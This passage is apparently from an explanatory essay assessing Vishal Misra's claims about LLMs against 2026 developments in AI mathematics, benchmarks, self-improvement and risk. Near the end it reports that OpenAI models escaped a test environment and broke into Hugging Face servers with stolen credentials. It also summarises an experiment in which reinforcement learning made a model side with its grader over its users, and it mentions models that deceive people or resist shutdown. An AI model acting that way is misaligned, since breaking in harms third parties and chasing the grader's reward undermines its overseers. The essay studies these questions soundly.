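Two results on the Riemann hypothesis show more clearly what the models and the people each supplied. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians get by extending the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + … to complex values of s. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros lie on a single line, apart from a set of well-understood exceptions. If true, it limits how irregular the primes can be. There are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the standard estimate of that number would be off by at most about 1.1 million.

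In August, Anthropic asked an unreleased version of Claude to try to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Brian Conrey had passed 40% in 1989, so human mathematicians had added less than two percentage points in over three decades. Claude built on their work and used 60 copies of itself to explore approaches and check results. TechSpot reports that people encouraged it with phrases such as "keep going" but gave it no detailed mathematical guidance. James Maynard, a mathematician at Oxford, said that the problem had needed a "new real idea" and that Claude's result seemed to provide one. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* stressed that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved.

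Three months later, on 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started the search in an easier area of mathematics and then steered it to another, where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Quanta, cited in Torres's *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (2026), contrasts these months of expert guidance with the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

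Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for proofs that computers can check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, estimates that this is more Lean code than people have ever written. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiles and proves the correct statement, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

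The proof is correct, but hardly anyone can yet say why it works. Alpöge's attempt at a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years, which fits Misra's view that LLMs connect existing knowledge. The Lean and Mathlib communities also refer to "new ideas in this proof", and mathematicians will have to extract those ideas before anyone can judge how new they are.

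People sometimes disagree about where the main idea came from. In September, OpenAI announced that its model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that before OpenAI tackled the problem, it had heard rumours of a method he and Alpöge had developed. OpenAI denied the allegations. If Buckmaster is right, this proof is weaker evidence of AI originality than the August result.

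### Solving problems and posing them

In all these cases, people had already stated the problem, whereas Einstein had no statement to prove and had to work out what a theory of gravity should look like. On Science Friday, the mathematician Emily Riehl said nobody had yet seen AI come up with problem statements or "new mathematical universes to explore". The main results of 2026 do not contradict her, though she seems to have said this before them, since the host was still asking whether AI had solved anything people could not.

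Mathematicians' reactions to an AI result in May, apparently the unit distance disproof, support both sides. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes one description of AI as capable of "original ingenious ideas". It also quotes Thomas Bloom, who wrote that AI was helping people to "more fully explore the cathedral of mathematics" they had built, which is close to Misra's idea of navigation. The two reactions are compatible, because a method can be original even when the field and the question are old.

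Mathematics is also an imperfect test of Misra's claim. Every theorem follows from axioms, and the usual axioms are in the training data, so in one sense the Riemann hypothesis was already in the model's knowledge. In physics, by contrast, Newton's laws and the measurements of Mercury's orbit do not logically imply curved spacetime, so someone has to propose the idea and test it against observations. The 2026 proofs refute the claim that LLMs cannot produce important new mathematics, but they are weaker evidence about whether an LLM could propose a theory like relativity.

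### How Misra has responded

In March 2026 Casado asked Misra whether the computer scientist Donald Knuth's recent experience with an LLM was a sign of generality. Knuth's problem was to divide the links of a particular network into three Hamiltonian cycles, which are loops that visit every point exactly once. The network has m³ points, and he wanted a method that works for every m above 2.

Misra said the case "validates what I've been talking about". In his account, the LLM solved one odd value of m after another and recorded what it learned after each attempt, which he called a "hacked" form of continual learning. He said the relevant mathematics was already well represented in the model's manifolds, and that with enough computing power an LLM "will find the right connection". The LLM then got stuck, and Knuth had to create the new manifold that led to the proof.

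In his note *Claude's Cycles*, Knuth gives Claude more credit than Misra does. After 31 explorations, Claude found a single construction that works for every odd m, though it failed to find one for even m. Misra is right that Knuth then supplied the proof that the odd construction always works. But the construction Claude found is a short program that covers infinitely many cases, so it is a small example of what Misra says deep learning cannot find.

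Misra's emphasis has moved in his later essays, which are listed on Columbia University's *Talks & Media* page. He made a concession in the title of a February 2026 essay, "AI Can Prove Theorems. It Can't Pick Which Ones Matter." In May he published "A Proof Is a Long Multiplication", whose title recalls his explanation of why step-by-step reasoning helps. Comparing a proof to long multiplication suits checking a proof better than finding one, since ten plausible moves at each of 100 steps give 10^100 possible routes. Mathematicians also call some human proofs original, even though those proofs consist of small valid steps too.

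Three essays from August, "After the Proof", "The Verifier Bottleneck" and "Taste Has No Denominator", turn to checking results and judging which ones are worth having. Both concerns are reasonable. Within mathematics, AI has advanced fastest where a computer can check the answer, and even people who draw far more alarming conclusions than Misra agree about the role of checking. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects the methods to generalise to "anything you can definitely test". No program can check whether a question is interesting, and in the Riemann work Alpöge supplied much of the judgement about where to look.

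Misra still defends the Einstein test, and in March he repeated that an LLM would fail it. But he has narrowed his broader claim. In 2025 he treated new mathematics as a mark of AGI, but by February 2026 he accepted that AI could prove theorems and said the limit was in choosing which ones to prove. This position fits the evidence better, but it is harder to test. Nobody has measured the edge of an LLM's manifold, so Misra can describe any success as a connection that was already available inside it. He could avoid this by naming in advance some open problems he thinks require a new manifold. The latest essay on his list is from September, two months before the Riemann proof.

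## What did Misra say about AGI, its timing and its risks?

In October 2025 Misra thought progress in LLMs was levelling off. According to the a16z Podcast summary, the surprising pace of progress from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had given way to refinements, like better cameras on new iPhones. More scale would bring more refinements, but AGI would need "an architectural advance". He also thought language was the wrong medium for some kinds of thinking. When he catches a ball, he said, he simulates its flight in his head rather than working out in words where it will land.

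Neither that summary nor the full transcript of his March 2026 appearance on The a16z Show contains a date for AGI. Misra said AGI requires models that can keep learning after training and that build causal models from less data. His only dated forecast was that "maybe" in six months Claude or Gemini would complete well-defined coding tasks without human intervention.

Others think AGI is already here. In September 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "I do think we're there." As AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, neither man gave a definition or a test. Misra had already conceded in March that LLMs pass the Turing test and do economically useful work. He compared this to a car outrunning a person, and Casado called definitions based on those criteria shallow. Much of the disagreement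 is therefore about what the word means. It is more useful to ask whether today's models lack the two abilities Misra names, and how much that matters.

### Continual learning

An LLM keeps what it picks up through in-context learning only until the conversation ends. Misra's cricket system therefore had to show GPT-3 the query language again with every question. Misra said that human synapses, by contrast, remain plastic throughout life.

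The obvious remedy, training the model further on new experience, risks what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network stores many skills in the same weights, so a change that helps with a new task can make it worse at an old one. Suppose a tiny model has two weights and its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. It first learns to output 2 when the input is (1, 1), and training from zero gives it the weights (1, 1). It then learns to output 3 when the input is (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that output, so training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1. The model now outputs 4 for (1, 1) instead of 2. The weights (3, −1) would give the correct output for both inputs, but nothing in the second round of training changes w₂.

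Developers can reduce forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training, which requires more training as the old material piles up. They can also protect the weights that old skills depend on, which leaves less room for new skills. Casado raised the further difficulty that a few new experiences may hardly affect a model that needs so much data and computing power to learn in the first place. Misra agreed that the problem was hard and did not propose a method.

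### Causal models

Misra's second condition is a move from correlation to causation. He relies on the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who ranks causal questions on three levels:

- **Association:** how likely is Y, given that someone observes X?
- **Intervention:** how likely is Y if someone makes X happen?
- **Counterfactual:** given what actually happened, what would have happened if X had been different?

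A made-up drug shows how the first two can conflict. Half the patients are mildly ill and half severely ill. The drug raises the recovery rate from 80% to 90% in mild cases and from 20% to 40% in severe ones, but doctors give it to 10% of the mild cases and 90% of the severe ones. In the hospital's records, 45% of treated patients recover and 74% of untreated patients do, so the drug looks harmful. To find the effect of giving it to everyone, one has to average over how ill the patients are:

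P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, severity) × P(severity)

This gives 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 40% = 65%, compared with 50% if nobody takes the drug. The counterfactual question is whether a particular patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it. The recovery rates are not enough to answer this, because the answer depends on how the drug acted in that patient.

Misra said that deep learning is excellent at association but does not reach the other two levels. To illustrate, he asked Casado what he would do if Misra threw a pen at him, and Casado said he would dodge it. Misra argued that Casado would do this by simulating the pen's path, not by calculating the probability of being hit. He connected this to his argument about Kolmogorov complexity by treating the mental simulator as a short program that explains the data.

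The pen is a weak example of the difference between LLMs and people, because a simulation can be Bayesian. Someone unsure how fast the pen is moving could simulate several paths and weight them by probability. Pearl also developed Bayesian networks, which became a standard way to represent causal models. Causal reasoning therefore goes beyond association, but it isn't an alternative to Bayesian inference.

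Misra is right about a model that learns only from passive observation, because two different causal structures can produce the same correlations, and more data of the same kind will not distinguish them. But when an AI agent changes a line of code and runs the program, it sees the result of its own intervention. Reinforcement learning can train a model on many such results. Ordinary training data also includes some evidence about interventions, because human text contains reports of experiments.

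Misra told Casado that LLMs are "definitely part of the solution" but that "there has to be something more". He sees his programme as related to the work of the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who wants models to predict the consequences of actions and use those predictions to plan. As of March, Misra had a direction but no new architecture. He hoped to bring a proposal to his next conversation with Casado.

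### Has progress levelled off?

The evidence from 2026 contradicts Misra's claim about the pace of progress. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In September 2026, Epoch reported that the best score had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November, it reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 174, five points above the previous record and ahead of that trend. At 14 points a year, a five-point gain would take about four months.

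Pretraining shows an even sharper change. In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which records its base models' loss on unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. Lower loss means better prediction. The evaluation group METR used these data that month in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* and calculated that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

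Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. They describe loss as L = L∞ + A × C^−α, where C is the computing power used in training, L∞ is the loss that no amount of computing can remove, and A and α are constants. If α is 0.05, ten times more computing removes about 11% of the reducible loss, and the next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains, so each step takes more computing and reduces the loss by less. METR's result is strong evidence against a plateau in next-token prediction, at least on OpenAI's code, but it does not show the cause. If a new architecture is responsible, the acceleration would partly support Misra's view that progress needs one.

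ARC-AGI-3 is more relevant to causal models. It places an agent in an unfamiliar environment without instructions in words, and the agent has to explore, infer the goal, work out how the environment responds and plan its actions. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while leading models scored under 1%. AGI Society reports that by September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7% on the standard setup. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% in November, which Zvi Mowshowitz covers in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

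An agent cannot do well on this test by recalling correlations from text, because it has to act and learn from the results. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, which counts against the idea that these models always need far more experience than people, though they start each new game with an enormous amount of earlier training. The environments are small and designed to be solvable, and ARC Prize itself cautions that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

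The same model scored 99.9% on a setup that preserved its reasoning between requests. Preserving the reasoning raised the score by 37 points, so Misra is right that memory matters. But the model's weights did not change, so better use of existing models may provide at least some of what he wants from continual learning.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its staff's work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on average than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%, although the two roughly tie on the Capabilities Index. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the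 key findings.

Those weaknesses resemble Misra's picture of models that navigate existing knowledge, but they do not show that his explanation is right. Poor judgement about what matters could also come from training that rewards finishing a task more than doing it well. This was also one organisation's work, and a model can improve a great deal and still fall below the standard for an employee.

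Benchmark scores can rise quickly even if no model learns continually, because developers improve the models between releases. They collect failures, build new training tasks and produce a better model, whose weights are again fixed. Each version may score higher than the last and still retain nothing its users teach it. Most benchmarks would not detect this, because they test a model on separate tasks rather than over months in the same job.

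Two kinds of result would count against Misra's view of what is missing. One would be an ordinary LLM that updated its weights throughout several months of work, steadily improved at the job and kept its older skills. The other would be an LLM that ran a few experiments on an unfamiliar system and then correctly answered both interventional and counterfactual questions about it. ARC-AGI-3 already comes close to testing the interventional part. A tester could add the counterfactual part by asking what would have happened after a different move, then replaying the game to check.

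### Can models improve themselves?

In the October 2025 episode Misra said that models can "self-improve up to a point", but that beyond it they can only generate what they have been trained on. There is a sound mathematical basis for this. If a model learns about the world from data D and then writes new text S without any further outside information, the text cannot contain more information about the world than the data did:

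I(world; S) ≤ I(world; D)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A model cannot discover the mass of a new particle by rereading its own essays.

But the inequality limits only information, and a system can become more skilled without new information. A program that knows the rules of chess already has all the information that determines the best move, yet it can become much stronger by playing against itself. The same applies to proving theorems. AI research also brings in new information, because every training run is an experiment. So Misra's limit holds for a closed system, but AI companies are not trying to improve their models in isolation.

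In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models to users. Misra's six-month forecast about coding therefore looks reasonable for some tasks and too optimistic for others.

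These figures do not measure self-improvement. People chose the tasks and assigned them to the agents, and OpenAI did not calculate how much the agents' work improved the next model. Completing 46% of tasks also does not mean that research is going almost twice as fast. Even if the tasks represented all of OpenAI's research, took people equal amounts of time and took the agents no time, people would still have to do the other 54%, so the work would go at most 1/0.54, or about 1.85, times as fast.

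Whether self-improvement stops depends on how each round of gains compares with the last. If one round raises a model's ability by 10 points and every later round yields half as much as the one before, the total gain approaches 20 points but never exceeds it. If every round yields at least as much as the previous one, the total has no ceiling. Misra expects the first pattern. OpenAI's figures show that agents can do more of the work, but not which pattern applies.

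### Consciousness, volition and risk

In March, Casado mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had "allegedly" said that nobody could rule out that models are conscious. Misra replied that one can rule it out, and described LLMs as "grains of silicon doing matrix multiplication", with no inner monologue. He said evolution shaped human brains with the objective "don't die, reproduce", while an LLM's objective is to predict the next token.

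Misra is more certain that LLMs are not conscious than his evidence justifies. Brains also consist of parts that seem unlikely to be conscious individually, and functionalist philosophers hold that consciousness depends on how the parts work together, not what they are made of. His experiments measure how well transformers predict, so they do not show whether a system has experiences. There are good reasons to doubt that LLMs are conscious, but a description of their arithmetic does not rule it out.

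Misra made a similar argument about reports that models had deceived people or resisted shutdown. He attributed this behaviour to training data, such as Isaac Asimov's stories and Reddit posts about machines that want to survive. He said an LLM trained on such stories will reproduce them, and he called it "a reflection" and "not a mind".

In September 2026, he applied the idea to an incident two months earlier, when OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face. In Columbia Engineering's *Columbia Experts Urge Calm Amid AI Panic* (2026), Misra said that agents have no "volition of their own" and pursue only what people trained them to pursue. He told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security of the test environments was "extremely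 lax" (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*).

OpenAI also treated the break-in mainly as a security problem at first. It later concluded, in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks". The two explanations are compatible, since better security could have stopped the models whatever led them to break in. But "what they were trained to do" can mean either what the developers wanted or what the training rewarded. A model that breaks into a server to complete a task may be acting in line with what its training rewarded while doing something its developers never wanted, and this requires no volition.

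An experiment from July 2026 separates these two meanings. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that its users or developers wanted another, then tested which it sided with. Later versions sided more with the grader.

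This is evidence against explaining such behaviour by stories alone. The versions came from the same run, so differences in the Asimov or Reddit text they were trained on cannot account for the trend. Reinforcement learning changed whose wishes the model followed. The result covers one model with artificially taught beliefs, and siding with a grader is much milder than resisting shutdown. Still, it identifies a way training can produce a model that pursues something other than what people want.

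Misra's more recent position is compatible with this. According to Columbia University's *Talks & Media* page, his remarks on the Hugging Face incident concerned "reward design" as well as poor security. In February he had discussed training incentives in connection with apparent self-preservation. No entry on the page mentions Højmark and colleagues' experiment. In September he published an essay, "Show Me the Loop: The AI Doom Scenarios, Catalogued". The title suggests that he wants people who predict disaster to identify a mechanism, and the experiment offers part of one.

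Misra considers misuse and poor security the more immediate dangers, and thinks superintelligence is further off than people claim. He has also argued that talk of extinction can increase the power of AI companies by entrusting regulation to them. He does not oppose oversight, though. In September he discussed outside auditors and auditors embedded in AI companies, and commented on what regulators lost when the US government withdrew a 2024 reporting rule for developers of the most advanced models.
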